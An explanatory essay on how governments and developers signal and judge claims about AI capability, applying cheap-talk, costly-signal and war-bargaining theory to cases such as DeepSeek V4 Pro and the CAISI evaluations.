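# Costly signals and cheap talk in judging claims about AI capability

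## What it means to judge a claim about AI capability

Governments and companies make claims about how capable their artificial intelligence (AI) systems are, and their rivals have to decide how much to believe them. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a model called V4 Pro, along with scores from its own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that tests AI models, calculated that those scores put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's own tests, the lag was about eight months.

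DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) estimated that the model's reasoning trailed the best models by three to six months. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described that range as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. Such estimates can differ without anyone lying, because people mean different things by "capable", run different tests, and see only part of the evidence.

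In signalling theory, a sender makes a claim or takes a revealing action, and a receiver has to judge it, as an employer judges an applicant's CV. This is difficult because of private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to act and the other side does not. The owner of a used car knows that the gearbox slips, but the buyer doesn't. Similarly, an AI developer knows which test results it left out of its announcement and which models it is training.

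The receiver of a signal is also rarely one person. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studied how states judge their adversaries' intentions, argued that perceptual biases and organisational interests influence which indicators an observer finds credible, so a country's leaders and its intelligence services may judge the same rival differently. The American government has given some of the work of judging AI capability to CAISI. According to NIST, the standards agency that houses it, CAISI assesses the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.

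### What capability covers

The word covers at least five things, and a country can lead on one while it trails on another.

Most claims concern best performance, the hardest task a model can complete under favourable conditions. Measurements of best performance vary between testers. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which models repair software, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. The likely causes are differences in the standing instructions, the software wrapped around the model and the amount of text the model may use while it works.

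Reliability is how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same task. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended network one time in ten. An attacker who can retry unnoticed has a serious weapon, but an air-defence crew would find a system that worked only one time in ten useless.

Cost and scale of use matter too. The evaluation that put V4 Pro eight months behind also found that, on five of seven benchmarks, it was cheaper to run than the American model closest to it in ability. How many copies of a model a country can run at once, and for how many people, depends more on chips and electricity than on the model's quality. A country with a slightly weaker model but ten times the hardware may get more work from AI.

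Military usefulness is the hardest of the five to judge from a test, since armed forces also need data, trained people and equipment that can use what the model produces. Before the Second World War, observers knew that tanks and bombers existed but misjudged what armies and air forces could do with them. The political scientist Robert Jervis recounts in *War and Misperception* (1988) that few people expected the blitzkrieg to bring France down, and that observers greatly overestimated strategic bombing.

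A lag measured in months reduces much of this to one number. CAISI's eight-month figure summarises test performance in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, but doesn't cover price, scale of use or military value.

### Why AI capability is hard to observe

Analysts can photograph a missile silo, count tanks and track a test launch from a ship, but their estimates can still be wrong. In the late 1950s, Americans commonly believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet advantage that did not exist, even though missiles can be counted. Jervis (2020), in *How I Got Here*, recalled writing a student paper on the gap in 1959.

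An analyst has much less to look at when judging an AI model. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that a developer sets by training it on data. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up 1.6 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A developer can keep the file in any building, and satellite pictures of the building don't show how well the model reasons.

A spy can also copy a model's files perfectly and leave the originals in place, so the owner may notice nothing and a third country has no missing object to trace. Developers can copy part of a model's ability without its files through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. The United States has accused Chinese developers of distillation on an industrial scale, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.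 If such an accusation is true, the copied model is no less strong, but it is doubtful whether its developer could have reached that level unaided. A government worried about who will lead in two years cares about that at least as much as about today's scores.

CAISI compared the two countries' most capable publicly released models. Developers choose what to release, so such a comparison omits any model that a company uses only in-house or a ministry keeps for itself. The gap between the best existing systems may therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between the best released ones.

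A test also gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, even when the tester has direct access to the model. Success shows that the model can do the task, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have succeeded with different instructions, more time or better tools.

Estimates also go out of date quickly. In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, third in the world. ABC News reported that by mid-September it stood ninth, behind newer American models.

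AI is in one respect easier to judge than weapons, because a rival can sometimes test the actual model. No state gives a rival its newest missile to test, but DeepSeek put V4 Pro's parameters online, and CAISI ran the model on hardware it chose.

### Capability and intention

Capability is what a party can do, as distinct from what it intends to do. A neighbour with a ladder long enough to reach your bedroom window can climb in, even if they have no wish to.

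Most signalling theory in international relations is about intentions, especially resolve, the willingness to fight rather than give way. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows why. *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, published in Just Security, cites military scholars who held that President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union would go, and that estimates of the number of missiles in Cuba were secondary.

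Work on costly signals in AI has largely kept the focus on promises and threats. A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down or fails to make good on a promise or threat. The definition suits a company's promise to test its models before release, because the company can break the promise later and suffer for it. It suits a claim about capability less well. "Our model can find flaws in banking software" is already true or false when a company announces it, so the company has nothing to back down from. The receiver therefore has to ask whether a sender without such a model could have said or done the same thing, and at what cost, rather than whether the sender would suffer for changing its mind.

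The history Jervis reviewed does not show that statesmen judge capabilities better than intentions, though one might expect them to, since with capabilities there is a fact to find. Jervis held that only war can settle the true state of the military balance, but that intentions may stay unknowable even afterwards, with every record open. The historian Ernest May argued that before the First World War the powers read one another's intentions more accurately than their capabilities, though Jervis considered even their reading of intentions questionable. Before the Second World War, they misjudged capabilities and judged intentions even worse.

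### Signals and indices

Jervis had supplied the basic tool for such judgments much earlier, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about how states project images of themselves and how other states see through them. Don Casler and Yarhi-Milo set out its two central definitions in the memorial roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. A signal is a statement or action whose meaning the parties have agreed on, openly or tacitly, such as a diplomatic note or a recalled ambassador. It is meant to influence the receiver, and a deceiver can send it as easily as an honest sender can. An index is a statement or action that carries some evidence in itself, because observers believe it to be "inextricably linked to the actor's capabilities or intentions". For example, a driver sends a signal when he tells a policeman that he is sober, while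 his attempt to walk a straight line is an index.

Whether evidence counts as an index depends on what observers believe, and observers can be wrong. An index works for as long as the receiver trusts the link between the evidence and the fact it is taken to show. A sender who learns which indices the receiver trusts can start to manufacture them. For example, a job applicant who hears that the boss judges people by their handshake can practise it beforehand.

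Jack Snyder (2000), in *Robert Jervis*, equated signals with what the field now calls cheap talk, and indices with costly signals. He described indices as too costly, or too integral to an actor's make-up, to fake. These are two separate reasons to believe an index, and the difference matters when judging capability. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), the political scientist Branislav Slantchev taught that a strong party can prove itself only by doing something that a weak one would not do, and added in a footnote, "Or could not do." The footnote's example is an Israeli paint-bombing of Egypt's Aswan Dam during the 1973 war, which Slantchev says an air force unable to destroy the dam could not have imitated.

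Current writers also use "signal" more loosely than Jervis did, for any statement or action from which a receiver draws a conclusion.

### The vocabulary of evidence

Cheap talk, in the strict sense, is a statement that costs nothing to make, that nobody can check and that brings no penalty if false, as when a stranger on a train claims to have been a fine chess player in his youth. A costly signal is an action that is informative because a sender without the claimed quality would lose more than they gained by taking it. Slantchev gives the example of a car warranty. The maker of a good car can offer ten years of repairs, but the maker of a bad car would lose too much money by matching the offer. Checkable evidence is something the receiver can test directly, so that a sender lacking the capability could not produce it. For example, someone who claims to speak Finnish can hold a conversation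 with a Finn.

Penalties can lend credibility to claims that would otherwise be cheap talk. A lying cost is a legal, financial or reputational penalty for a sender whose claim proves false, such as the fine for signing a false tax return. An audience cost is the political damage a leader suffers, at home or abroad, for going back on a public statement. A parent who tells all the children there will be no television tonight and then relents suffers a similar loss on a small scale.

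A signal helps the receiver tell strong senders from weak ones only if the two act differently, in which case they are said to separate. If they act alike, they pool. Car makers separate if only the good ones offer a ten-year warranty, and pool if they all advertise "quality you can trust".

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change the receiver's opinion. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If ninety visitors in a hundred arrive with wet coats when it is raining, and one in a hundred when it is dry, a wet coat has a likelihood ratio of 90 in favour of rain. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the receiver's opinion unchanged, however impressive it looks.

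Mistaken beliefs about strength matter most when they lead to war. Theorists of war describe what is at stake using the bargaining range, which is the set of peaceful deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Two neighbours who quarrel over a strip of garden have a bargaining range if some division of it would leave both better off than a lawsuit. Each neighbour's opinion of his chances in court determines which divisions he will accept.

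The frontier is the most capable set of AI models existing at a given time. It advances as better models appear, and "eight months behind" describes a model's distance from it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, so that anyone with the hardware can run and test it. A held-out test has questions that the developer has not seen and cannot have trained on. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are government bodies that test AI models they did not build.

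### The kinds of signal

A government judging the strength of a rival's AI has seven main kinds of signal. It can watch weapon tests, parades and the use of AI-enabled weapons in war. It can download open-weight models, read benchmark scores, and add up spending on chips and data centres. It can watch live demonstrations or check published results, such as a mathematical proof, for itself. It can also consider companies' statements about models that outsiders cannot test, and national leaders' statements about their countries' standing. V4 Pro gave Washington two of these signals at once, benchmark scores and downloadable weights.

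## Why states and developers misrepresent their strength

Senders distort signals of strength because they benefit from it. The best-developed account of how governments benefit is in the theory of war. War kills people and destroys things the two sides could have divided, so two governments that both knew how a war would end should prefer to agree on a similar settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked what prevents such agreements.

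### The bargaining model

Fearon imagined two parties dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if side A would win a war with probability p, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p minus A's costs to p plus B's costs. Because the costs of war create this range, it exists even when one side is much stronger. Fearon's proof assumes that leaders dislike all-or-nothing gambles and that the sides can divide the prize. He thought neither assumption was very demanding, since states can usually compensate one another with money or concessions elsewhere.

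If each party is certain of winning, however, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Fearon asked how rational leaders could disagree so much. He adopted the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each side must know something that the other doesn't. But they could then share what they know, and both would avoid the cost of the war.

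In a simple example, two states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. State A knows whether it is strong or weak, but state B doesn't.

| | A is strong | A is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| What war is worth to A | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| What war is worth to B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| A's share in deals that both prefer to war | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
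| Midpoint deal | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and can make one offer. If B offers 0.7, A accepts whatever its strength, and B keeps 0.3. If B offers 0.4, weak A accepts and B keeps 0.6, but strong A fights and B gets 0.2, so B averages 0.4. B therefore offers 0.4 and accepts an even chance of war, although in either case there is a deal that both sides prefer to war. B would offer 0.7 only if it put the chance that A is strong above three quarters. The result doesn't depend on using midpoints. If B instead offered the least that weak or strong A would accept, it would average about 0.45 from the low offer and 0.4 from the high one, and would still choose the low one.

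Strong A would like to convince B that it is strong. If B believed it, strong A would get 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it can expect from fighting, a gain of 0.1. But weak A would gain 0.3 from the same claim, because B would give it 0.7 instead of 0.4. Weak A therefore has three times as much reason to say anything that strong A can say for free. B knows this, so it ignores such claims and keeps its offer at 0.4. Weak A gains nothing from its readiness to lie, since it gets 0.4 either way. Strong A loses, and so does B, which would average 0.45 if it knew which type of A it faced.

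Fearon proved more generally that if an announcement changes neither side's payoffs, the receiver makes the same demand whatever it hears (leaving aside cases where it picks its demand at random), so the risk of war does not change. Attaching a cost to the announcement can help, but a flat fee would not, because weak A would pay more than strong A to make the receiver hold the same belief.

Fearon's main historical case on capability is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. Before the war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, and the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 1. Japan's confidence came partly from private information. It had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and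 it knew how far its own little-tested army had improved. Fearon argued that Japan couldn't convey this to Russia, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about its troops, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia defeat the plan.

The case is good evidence that such disagreements happen, but weaker evidence about what causes them. Many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt, and they might have done so even with accurate information.

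### Commitment problems

Fearon's other main cause of war is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Suppose both states in the example know that A is weak this year and that a new weapon will make it strong from next year. Once A is strong, B can expect only 0.3 a year. Even if A hands over the whole prize this year, B collects 1 now and 0.3 in each of the next nine years, or 3.7 over the decade. If B attacks now, it has a 0.6 chance of holding the prize for all ten years, which is worth 6 before the cost of the war. B does better by attacking unless the war costs it more than 2.3 years' worth of the prize.

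A would happily promise to stay generous, but B can't hold it to the promise. Nobody in this story is lying or mistaken, so better evidence about A's strength would not prevent the war. B attacks because it knows exactly how strong A is going to be. (Fearon also considered a third cause, prizes that the sides cannot divide, and found it less convincing.)

### Reasons to look weak

Japan in 1904 had reasons to hide its strength as well as to advertise it. Fearon thought such concealment a plausible source of disagreements about power, but conceded that nobody had worked out the theory. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, supplied a large part of it, starting from the Korean War. In late November 1950 the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced over 440,000 United Nations troops. China had in fact moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North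 Korea, over mountain roads and under orders to hide by day. The offensive that General MacArthur launched on 24 November collapsed under their counter-attack. China had wanted to keep the Americans from unifying Korea by force, yet it hid the army that might have deterred them. (Some historians dispute the premise and think that Chinese leaders wanted the fight.)

Slantchev argues that a strong state has two incompatible aims. It wants its rival to think it strong while they bargain, but if bargaining fails, it wants the rival to have thought it weak and prepared accordingly. In his model, state A knows its own strength and makes a demand. He adds one decision to the bargaining story: if state B refuses the demand, it can arm further before the war starts.

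In the earlier example, suppose arming takes 0.1 from B's payoff and cuts strong A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.45, but weak A's only from 0.4 to 0.35. Arming is then worthwhile for B only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is above one in four. If B starts with even odds that A is strong, Slantchev's formulas imply that weak A always asks for 0.575, while strong A asks for 0.65 two times in three and 0.575 the rest of the time. B always accepts 0.575 but rejects 0.65 a quarter of the time, and strong A must then fight an enemy that has armed. On average the two demands are worth the same to strong A, so it is willing to make either. It imitates weak A just often enough that B, on hearing the smaller demand, puts the chance that A is strong at one in four and doesn't arm.

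With different figures, the strong side may want B to refuse the modest demand, because it would rather fight an unprepared enemy than accept the terms on offer. In either case, a missing signal is poor evidence of weakness, because some strong sides in this model make modest demands. A receiver that distrusts boasts therefore cannot assume that modesty is honest.

Slantchev also worked out that such feints become more common as arming becomes more expensive for the rival, because the rival then puts off arming. They become rarer as surprise does more damage, because a rival with a lot to lose from surprise arms on slight suspicion, and a feint then achieves little.

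States have the same motive to conceal much of their military AI. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, pointed out that many plans for using it depend on speed, stealth and surprise, so a state that reveals such a capability to threaten a rival also shows the rival what to prepare against. A rival that learns that a new training method works may also respond by non-military means, such as copying the method or spending more on the race. The commitment problem gives states another motive for secrecy, because a state that expects to be much stronger next year has good reason to hide this from its rivals now.

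### What developers gain

While states bargain over territory, AI developers compete for customers, investors and researchers, which gives them reason to overstate what their models can do. A customer choosing between two models at similar prices will usually take the one that seems more capable. An investor has to pay for a developer's chips years before any profits arrive, and would rather fund a likely leader. A researcher with several job offers may want to work on the most advanced models.

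Other audiences give developers reason to understate what their models can do. If a law imposes duties on models above some level of danger, a developer saves money and time by rating its model just below that level. A developer that announces its model could help an amateur make a pathogen also gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the danger. A Chinese company whose model looks too close to the American frontier may prompt Washington to tighten its export controls on chips, and the company has reason not to disclose any restricted chips it obtained. Export controls can also reward boasting, though, because a strong model that a company says it trained on few chips suggests that the controls don't work.

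A developer may also gain by exaggerating a rival's strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers to winning the AI race with China. An American company that wants lighter rules therefore benefits when officials believe Chinese laboratories are close behind.

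Whether a claim overstates or understates a capability thus depends on the audience and the capability. The same company may exaggerate its model's programming ability and play down its biology ability, perhaps in the same document. This makes DeepSeek's admission that V4 Pro trailed the best models hard to interpret. A company interested only in sales would probably not have volunteered it, but a company worried about export controls might have, and so might an honest one. The lag DeepSeek reported was still shorter than the one CAISI measured.

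Foreign governments read claims that companies make for customers, and may take them as statements about a nation. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers responding to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, consistently connected the company's abilities with American state power. A sales pitch can therefore change a rival's military estimate even if no government intended to send a signal.

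### When openness makes a race more dangerous

If private information causes wars, making everyone's strength public would seem to make everyone safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines that idea for a different danger, an accident on the way to a powerful new technology. In its model, two states race to build a technology that may cause a disaster harming both. Each state decides how much of its research capability to give up for safety. Giving up more lowers its performance and so its chance of winning, but also lowers the chance of disaster if it wins and uses the technology. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 minus "enmity", a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state minds losing.

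The model's other important quantity is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance determines who wins. At a decisiveness of 1, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time. At a decisiveness of 6 it wins about 65 per cent, and at very high values it always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues then compared three situations: no state knows anybody's capability, not even its own; each state knows only its own; and both capabilities are public.

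The first situation is never more dangerous than the second. A state that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind cuts fewer corners than one that knows it is weak, because it doesn't know whether cutting them will help.

Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. If the states learn that they are far apart, the laggard sees little point in taking risks and the leader can be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. This second effect can be severe. In the most decisive kind of race, with enmity at 0.9, the leader's safety is the gap between the two capabilities divided by 0.9. The leader takes no risk if the gap is 0.9 or more, but the chance of disaster is one half if the gap is 0.45 and nine in ten if it is 0.09.

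Decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In a simulation with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when decisiveness was below 6 and more dangerous when it was above 6. When a small lead settles the race and the rivals are bitter, a state that knows its rival is level has a strong incentive to cut corners. A strong state that knows only its own strength stays fairly careful, because it doesn't learn that its rival is just as strong. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains little, and the benefit of identifying states that are hopelessly behind matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that openness helps early in a technology's development, while nobody is sure what will work, and can do harm near the end. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), checks on rivals' research similarly slow the race during development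 but introduce instability in the final stage, when one side might break out.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated their results with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". They argue that he hoped the Americans would give up the race. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. Proof of strength also made a close rival speed up. After the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in October 1957, the United States hurried its delayed programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

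These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers picked them as illustrations, and South Africa may have had no neighbour able to race against it. What each side knows is also fixed in the model. States can't choose to disclose, spy or lie, which the researchers list as future work. Khrushchev's boast therefore falls partly outside the model, because he made a public claim without making the facts public, and left the Americans to fear the worst.

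How safe it is to be open about AI capability depends largely on how decisive the race is. If AI systems speed up the research that produces the next systems, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it, and evidence that two countries are level would be dangerous. If competitors can copy the leader's progress within a year, small leads matter less and openness is safer.

States may refuse to be open about their AI capabilities because doing so would also reveal other information. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state might endure an arms race rather than submit to checks that expose military secrets. It also suggests inexpensive ways to limit the exposure, such as keeping the computers that train the most advanced models separate from those the armed forces use.

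### Bargaining over advanced AI

Several writers have applied Fearon's theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Rendall and colleagues argue that private information could lead to war because AI capability is so hard to observe. Two governments could reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and each could start fighting in the expectation of winning. One of them might not know that its rival had already hacked into its systems.

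The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the think tank RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. She argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when nobody can tell how far rivals have got, and that a faster race could be safer if governments could follow its progress through published evaluations and the amount of computing that developers use. Elsewhere in the collection, Miles Brundage argues that fast competition is itself dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners on safety. The model of Emery-Xu and colleagues gives some support to both views, since visible progress makes a race less intense when the gap between rivals is wide but more intense when it is narrow.

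Fearon's theory assumes that each side knows its own strength and hides it, but the owner of an AI model may not know what the model would be worth in a war, because nobody has fought one with it. Fearon recognized in 1995 that experts with the same facts can still disagree about how a new technology will affect a battle, and he attributed this to the limits of human reasoning rather than to private information. Even if a government published everything it knew about its models, its rival could still come to a different estimate of their military value.

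Fearon's chapter in the collection gives a reason to think these errors matter less between nuclear powers. He doubts that AGI could produce either a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence against nuclear weapons, so a state that can still destroy some of its attacker's cities remains extremely dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's AI. On this view, a country that misjudges a rival's AI could still lose a disputed province or end up in a crisis, but it would be unlikely to start a war of conquest as a result.

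The main objection to this argument is that private information is the lesser problem. If one country is about to acquire AI powerful enough to dominate the rest, its rivals may have no doubt about its strength and still fear that, once it is ahead, no one will be able to hold it to its promises. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem. Patell and Guest distinguish the two problems by what would solve them. If honest information about motives and capabilities would be enough to avert a preventive war, the problem is one of information. If the leader would have reason to break its word later, someone must also change what the leader can do or gain. They cite the political scientist Robert Powell, who showed that a shift in power can make bargaining fail even when both sides have complete information.

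The objection is right that truthful evidence would not be enough to keep the peace. In the ten-year example above, B attacked because it knew that A would become stronger. But B was still acting on a belief about A's capability, and beliefs can be false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that what leaders believe about a rival's progress matters more for stability than the progress itself, so an imagined breakthrough could provoke an attack as readily as a real one. Patell and Guest add that doubt can also favour peace, since rivals who aren't sure that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States is close to one, need less reassurance to hold back. A company that tells investors it is a year from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, reduces that doubt whether or not the claim is true.

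## When statements that cost nothing carry information

In the bargaining example, weak A and strong A both say "strong", so the word has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives B no information. This happens because A wants B to believe it is strong whether or not it is. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker lacks that incentive.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) compares two versions of a job interview. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but Rayco, the company hiring her, does not. Rayco has a demanding job, which needs high ability, and an undemanding one, which a person of high ability would do badly because of boredom. In the first version, Sally wants the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can take her word. In the second, the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor her work, so she wants that job whatever her ability, and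 Rayco learns nothing when she says her ability is high. Weak A resembles a low-ability Sally who wants the better salary.

The listener therefore has to ask whether the speaker would want to be believed even if the claim were false. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) gives the example of an applicant for a pilot's job who has never flown. The applicant has little reason to claim a thousand hours of flying experience, because getting the job would mean having to fly the plane. A developer selling a model to a hospital that will rely on it every day is in a similar position. A developer courting an investor who won't find out for years has more reason to make a false claim.

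Even when honest talk is possible, the listener may ignore it. If B ignores everything A says, A may as well talk nonsense, which B is then right to ignore. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think it is an absurd prediction for people who share a language, since listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They also cite bargaining experiments in which people who could talk did better than purely selfish players could in theory, apparently because some of them told the truth when lying would have benefited them. Governments with long experience of deceiving each other may be less trusting than the volunteers in an experiment.

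### How much a biased sender can convey

Many senders want to exaggerate, but only up to a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such a sender can convey. In the standard case, the truth is a number equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. The receiver's loss is the squared distance between its estimate and the truth, while the sender's loss is the squared distance between that estimate and a point b above the truth. If b is 0.1, a developer whose model deserves 0.5 wants the receiver to estimate 0.6, and would dislike an estimate of 0.7 as much as one of 0.5.

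Exact figures can't be credible here. If the receiver believed them, a developer whose true level is 0.5 would say 0.6. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would say 0.7. Rougher statements can be credible because the developer could then exaggerate only by a large amount, which may push the receiver's estimate higher than the developer wants.

Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a game theory course at MIT, derives a limit on the number of messages by starting with a sender whose true value lies on the boundary between two of them. The receiver answers each message with the midpoint of the band it covers. The sender on the boundary must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or senders close to it would switch messages. Since that sender wants an estimate b above the truth, it is indifferent only if the upper band is longer than the lower one by 4b. With N bands, the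 shortest of length x, the lengths add up to Nx + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since x must be positive, N messages are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

With b at 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the sender can use at most two. The messages mean "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", and they lead the receiver to estimate 0.15 and 0.65 respectively. A sender at 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. A sender at 0.2 would like 0.3, so it prefers the estimate of 0.15 that follows from the honest message to 0.65.

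| Sender's bias, b | Most messages possible | Boundaries between them | Receiver's average squared error, compared with hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | six, closer together at the low end | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 37% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

When b reaches 0.25, the expression for two messages equals 1, and the messages carry no information. When b is smaller, modest claims are more precise than bold ones. With b at 0.1, for example, "below 0.3" leaves the receiver with a range 0.3 wide, while "above 0.3" leaves a range 0.7 wide.

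The vagueness also hurts the sender. Its average loss at b = 0.1 is about 0.041, but it would be only 0.010 if the sender could commit to reporting the exact truth.

Two of the model's assumptions make talk more informative. Both sides know b, whereas a foreign ministry has to guess how much a laboratory wants to exaggerate. The sender also wants an estimate only a little above the truth. A sender that wants the highest possible estimate, as weak A does, can convey nothing about a single quantity through talk alone.

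A sender who would praise everything may still be able to make credible comparisons. Wolitzky describes an example by the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods, a buyer will take at most one, and the seller doesn't care which. Praise for either good on its own is uninformative, but the seller can truthfully say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer that would praise all its models without limit might honestly say which one writes better software. This fails if the developer has a reason to push one product, such as a higher profit margin.

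### Where interests coincide

Talk works best when both sides want the same outcome. Farrell and Rabin imagine two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with four restaurants. If Susan says she is going to the second one, Roberto can believe her, because she wants him to believe it only if it is true. Believing her also gives him a reason to go there, which gives her a reason to keep her word.

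Rival governments sometimes share an interest in each other knowing what an AI model can do. If both fear that criminals will use a model to rob banks, either can usefully tell the other about its capabilities. The receiver should still consider whether the sender would gain from a false alarm, for instance because the model's developer competes with a company in the sender's country.

A shared interest isn't always enough to make a statement informative. Suppose two hunters each get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other, with no competition for the rabbits, gets 8. Both do best by hunting stag together, but a hunter who plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since that raises her own payoff from 7 to 8. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that a promise to hunt stag therefore carries no information.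 Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help a good deal in practice.

### Reputation and the rival's reaction

Game theorists use "cheap talk" to cover more than statements that carry no penalty for lying. They call a message costless if all its consequences come from how others react to it. In Trager's example, a signal that takes $100 to send is costly, while one that is free to send is costless even if it leads the receiver to take $100 from the sender.

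Much diplomacy consists of free statements in this broader sense, and officials do draw conclusions from them. Trager (2016), in *The Diplomacy of War and Peace*, reports that diplomatic encounters produced about half of the inferences in British foreign policy documents written between the Crimean War and the First World War. That figure doesn't measure how often the inferences were right.

One reason to believe diplomats is that they will need people to believe them in the future. In Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2002), states face repeated disputes, and a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and get its way in the near future. Trager adds in a review that states in this model still bluff when an issue is worth risking their reputation but not worth a war. They also fight over more issues than they otherwise would, to protect their reputation for honesty. Under a wide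 range of assumptions, this second effect is larger, so honest diplomacy makes war more likely overall.

Reputation can discourage false claims about capability only if somebody finds out the truth while the sender still has more claims to make. If a developer exaggerates what a model can do and then releases it, outsiders may contradict the claim within days, but they may never do so if the developer keeps the model in-house.

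Trager identified another reason to believe cheap talk, which doesn't depend on reputation. In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately, and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The wording was too vague for anyone to accuse Germany later of breaking a promise. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria, and a Russian diplomat wrote that his government had abandoned the idea of declaring war because of Bismarck's warning.

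Trager's explanation is that Germany took a risk by answering as it did. Russia might have responded by allying with France, Germany's main enemy, which would have hurt Germany whether or not it fought for Austria. If Germany had cared little about Austria, it would have kept Russia's friendship by promising neutrality. In Trager's model, a threatened state can give in, stand firm, prepare for war or strike first, so a threat may harm the state that makes it.

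Such threats carry information only when a state's incentives to overstate and to understate its resolve are roughly balanced. If the rival is very likely to give in, every state makes threats, so they reveal nothing about resolve. If the rival is very likely to prepare for war, determined states keep quiet to catch it unready, which can lead to wars that a warning would have prevented.

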